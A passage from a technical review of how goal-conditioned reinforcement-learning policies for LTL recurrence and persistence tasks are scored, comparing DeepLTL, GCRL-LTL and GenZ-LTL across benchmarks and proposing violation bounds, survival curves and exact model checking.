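Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the protocols differ between rows. Guo and colleagues ran episodes of 10,000 steps, ten times the training length. But even in these comparisons, GCRL-LTL ranges from slightly behind DeepLTL to far ahead of it, so the choice of formulas can't be the whole explanation.

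JAXOLOTL also replaced the physics of the ZoneEnv robot with a simpler model, and ran GCRL-LTL there with a discrete set of actions. Either change might have helped GCRL-LTL. However, the ranking also flips in LetterWorld, a grid that has no physics to simplify and whose actions were discrete from the start. On a task with four letters to keep visiting, DeepLTL scored 3.1 in the older test and 3.4 in JAXOLOTL, while GCRL-LTL went from 1.5 to 6.0. (The older version had two forbidden letters and the newer one has one.)

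A LetterWorld task with three letters to visit provides another check. Guo and colleagues used episodes of 750 steps and JAXOLOTL uses 75, so the older counts are divided by ten here. On that scale, GenZ-LTL scores 10.2 in the older test and 9.8 in the newer one, DeepLTL scores 4.8 and 5.3, and GCRL-LTL scores 2.3 and 8.8. Only GCRL-LTL's score changes much, so the most likely cause is a difference in how it was implemented or trained for the two papers.

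Jackermeier and colleagues checked their implementations, which had success rates within 1.1% of the reference results on finite ZoneEnv tasks. Success rates would not necessarily reveal a change in speed. In the 2025 tests, GCRL-LTL took about 450 steps on some tasks that DeepLTL finished in 300. A faster version could have a similar success rate but complete many more rounds.

These finite scores don't show which method is more likely to satisfy GF a, which requires a to hold infinitely often. A ranking by rounds per episode can flip because one method got faster, even if its chance of satisfying GF a stayed the same.

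### What the automaton counts

The counts in the persistence column are in the hundreds because an LDBA for FG a, once it has jumped, makes an accepting visit at every step the robot stays in the region. For a patrol, the automaton makes one accepting visit per round. Jackermeier and colleagues sensibly average the two kinds of task separately.

Counts can be hard to compare even among recurrence tasks, because easy formulas with short rounds can raise an average enough to hide near-failures on others. In one JAXOLOTL environment, where a robot arm has to touch coloured spheres, SemLTL averages 13.6 rounds over ten formulas and StructLTL averages 15.3. Nearly half of SemLTL's total comes from two formulas on which the arm ends up alternating between just two spheres. On three other formulas, SemLTL averages 2.8, 1.3 and 1.1 rounds, while StructLTL never averages below 10.7.

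The count can also change when the formula stays the same. The two-state automaton for GF a accepts the same infinite traces if it starts in its accepting state q₁ instead of q₀. But if the evaluator counts the starting state, every episode gains one visit, including those in which the robot never charges. The extra visit matters a lot when the policies being compared make two or three visits, though hardly at all when they make 50.

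Other equivalent automata can change the count by a factor. For example, one that accepts only on every second arrival at the charger would halve the score. With three places to visit, an automaton may require the order a, b, c. A robot that circles a, c, b then needs two circuits for each counted round, because it passes c before b on each circuit. Guo and colleagues avoid this by counting a round once the robot has visited all the places, in any order.

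### Three ways to score staying put

For persistence, Jackermeier and Abate count the steps the robot remains in the region after the automaton's jump. Guo and colleagues count backwards from the last step of the episode until they reach a step outside the region. JAXOLOTL counts accepting visits.

Suppose a robot enters the region at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode, and the automaton jumps at once. The robot leaves at step 600, returns at step 601 and stays inside through the last step, 999. The count after the jump is 500 and the backward count is 399. If the robot then stays inside forever, its trace satisfies FG a, because the formula allows any finite number of departures. The automaton's run has still failed, because it jumped before the robot's last departure.

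The backward count does not penalize an early commitment, but it depends heavily on the last step. It is above zero exactly when FG a is true under LTLf, so a robot that spends 899 steps in the region and drifts out at the final step scores 0.

The choice of measure may partly explain why GCRL-LTL's persistence results vary so much. On the task of staying in one colour, its score was 47% of DeepLTL's in the 2025 paper and about 4% in JAXOLOTL. Guo and colleagues found 76% on a harder task, using the backward count. GCRL-LTL does not learn when to jump, so the 2025 test made the jump for it as soon as the robot entered the region. If the robot then left the region, it lost the rest of its score under the 2025 measure, but it could still recover under the backward count.

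### A fast policy that fails and a slow one that lasts

Counting completed rounds can rank a policy that is certain to fail eventually above one that never fails. Suppose a fast robot completes a round in 20 steps but has a 1% chance per round of getting stuck permanently, while a slow robot takes 40 steps and never gets stuck.

In 1,000 steps the slow robot completes 25 rounds. The fast robot has time for 50, and it completes round i only if it has survived all i rounds so far, so its expected count is

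0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁵⁰ = 99 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 39.1.

The fast robot scores much higher, although it satisfies GF a with probability 0 and the slow robot satisfies it with probability 1. The table also includes longer episodes and a second fast robot with a smaller risk.

| | Fast, 1% risk per round | Fast, 0.1% risk per round | Slow, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in 1,000 steps | 39.1 | 48.7 | 25 |
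| Rounds in 10,000 steps | 98.3 | 393 | 250 |
| Rounds in 100,000 steps | 99.0 | 992 | 2,500 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Longer episodes help because the fast robots' counts level off at 99 and 999 while the slow robot's keeps growing. The slow robot overtakes the first fast robot after about 3,150 steps and the second after about 31,800. A risk ten times smaller requires a test about ten times longer, so an episode ten times the training length will reveal some of these policies but not others. No fixed length reveals them all, for the same reason that no fixed number of samples gives a PAC guarantee.

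### Violation rates as upper bounds

Guo and colleagues report a second number that is more informative about the infinite property. For finite tasks, they divide episodes into those that satisfied the formula, those that violated it and the rest, which are the three verdicts of LTL₃. On one ZoneEnv task, GCRL-LTL satisfied the formula in 73% of episodes and violated it in 9%. Had the other 18% continued, the satisfaction probability would have been between 73% and 91%.

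For a recurrence task with a safety requirement, no episode ever counts as a success, but violations still count as failures. The lower limit is therefore 0 and the upper limit is 1 minus the violation rate. These are the results for visiting blue and green forever while staying out of yellow and magenta:

| Method | Accepting visits | Violation rate | Highest possible satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
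| GenZ-LTL | 55.2 | 7% | 93% |
| DeepLTL | 30.0 | 39% | 61% |
| GCRL-LTL | 30.0 | 37% | 63% |

Apart from sampling error, the bound in the last column depends only on the violation rates. More visits would not raise it, and a longer test could only lower it. For a plain patrol with no safety requirement, the violation rate is always 0, so the bound is 100% and uninformative.

If the risk is constant over time, DeepLTL's violation rate of 39% in 10,000 steps corresponds to about 5% in 1,000 steps and over 99% in 100,000. A test at the training length of 1,000 steps would therefore have made DeepLTL look much safer.

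One has to read the average visit count and the violation rate together, because Guo and colleagues average the visits only over episodes without a violation. If getting stuck counted as a violation, the fast robot with the 1% risk would have a violation rate of 39% and a score of 50 visits in 1,000 steps, which is higher than its average of 39.1 over all episodes. If it got stuck without breaking any safety requirement, for instance by rolling down a ramp, the violation rate would not count it.

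JAXOLOTL does not separate these effects for infinite tasks. Two of its ZoneEnv formulas differ only in that one adds "never enter purple". The addition lowers GCRL-LTL's average from 6.0 rounds to 4.5 and DeepLTL's from 3.3 to 2.3, but GenZ-LTL's only from 6.7 to 6.6. A robot could lose rounds because it spends time driving around purple or because it drives into purple and violates the formula. The average doesn't show which happened.

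### Survival over time

A single violation rate also doesn't show whether the risk is constant or comes from a few difficult layouts. Suppose 39% of runs have failed by step 10,000. If the risk is constant, 63% will have failed by step 20,000, but if the failures come from difficult layouts, the other 61% may never fail.

A survival curve would help distinguish these cases. It plots the share of runs that have not yet failed against the number of steps or completed rounds. With a constant risk, the curve falls by the same proportion in each interval, whereas a few bad layouts make it drop early and then flatten. A flat stretch doesn't prove that the curve will stay flat, since a rarer failure may appear only in runs longer than the test.

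If a robot gets stuck without violating anything, the evaluator sees only that visits have stopped. To mark the run as failed, the evaluator has to decide how long a gap is too long, which brings back the problem of choosing a deadline. Reporting the time since the last visit for each run at least shows how many runs are in doubt.

Such tests are becoming faster to run. JAXOLOTL evaluates DeepLTL 79 times as fast as the original code and GenZ-LTL 34 times as fast, so episodes ten times as long would still take less time than the original episodes did with the original code. If one policy ran 512 episodes of 50 rounds each without a failure, and the risk of failure were the same in every round, we could be 95% confident that this risk was below about 0.012% per round. At a risk of 0.012%, half of all runs would still fail within about 5,900 rounds.

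### Environments where mistakes last

Longer tests can reveal only failures that are possible in the environment, and ordinary ZoneEnv has no irreversible transitions. Jackermeier and colleagues also tested finite tasks in a version where entering a purple region removes every green region for the rest of the episode. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL, which had the two highest recurrence scores in ordinary ZoneEnv, succeeded in 70.0% and 66.9% of these episodes, compared with 92.7% for StructLTL and 83.6% for DeepLTL.

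In an even simpler test, the robot chooses between two one-way conveyor belts and then has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is on only one belt. With two or more targets, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, as a robot would if it always took the same belt. Their action policies are given only the current subgoal, and the first target is on both belts, so the first subgoal doesn't indicate which belt to take.

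Both tests are finite, but a patrol could fail in the same way. If the task were to keep visiting red and green forever, one trip through purple would make it impossible. Recurrence tasks in the modified ZoneEnv would therefore test endurance better than recurrence tasks run only where the robot can undo its mistakes.

### Calculating the probability exactly

When the environment is small and fully known, a program can calculate the satisfaction probability directly, without using the count. It finds the sets of states where a run can settle permanently in the Markov chain formed by the policy and the environment, checks which sets contain an accepting state, and solves a system of linear equations for the probability that a run ends up in one of those.

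LetterWorld has 49 cells and the patrol automaton has three states, so a fixed layout allows at most 147 combinations. The robot's moves are deterministic. If its policy is also deterministic and depends only on the cell and the automaton state, some combination must recur within 147 steps, after which the robot repeats the same loop forever. The robot satisfies the patrol formula if that loop contains an accepting visit and violates it otherwise. The 750-step episodes used by Guo and colleagues are long enough to determine whether such a policy satisfies the formula.

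This is consistent with the fact that no prefix can prove GF a. The proof depends on knowing that the robot will do the same thing whenever it returns to the same combination, which the trace alone doesn't show. DeepLTL's policy also depends on the sequence it is following, and GenZ-LTL's on how long it has been pursuing a subgoal, so both would need a larger chain. Averaging the exact results over many random layouts would estimate the satisfaction probability itself.

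Shao and Kwiatkowska, Hahn and colleagues, and Kazemi and colleagues all model-checked policies learned with small tables of values. The recurrence results for DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and JAXOLOTL don't include exact probabilities, so they can't show how closely the visit count tracks the infinite property. The continuous states of ZoneEnv and the robot arm rule out a simple calculation of these probabilities, but in LetterWorld they could be compared directly with visit counts for the same neural-network policies.
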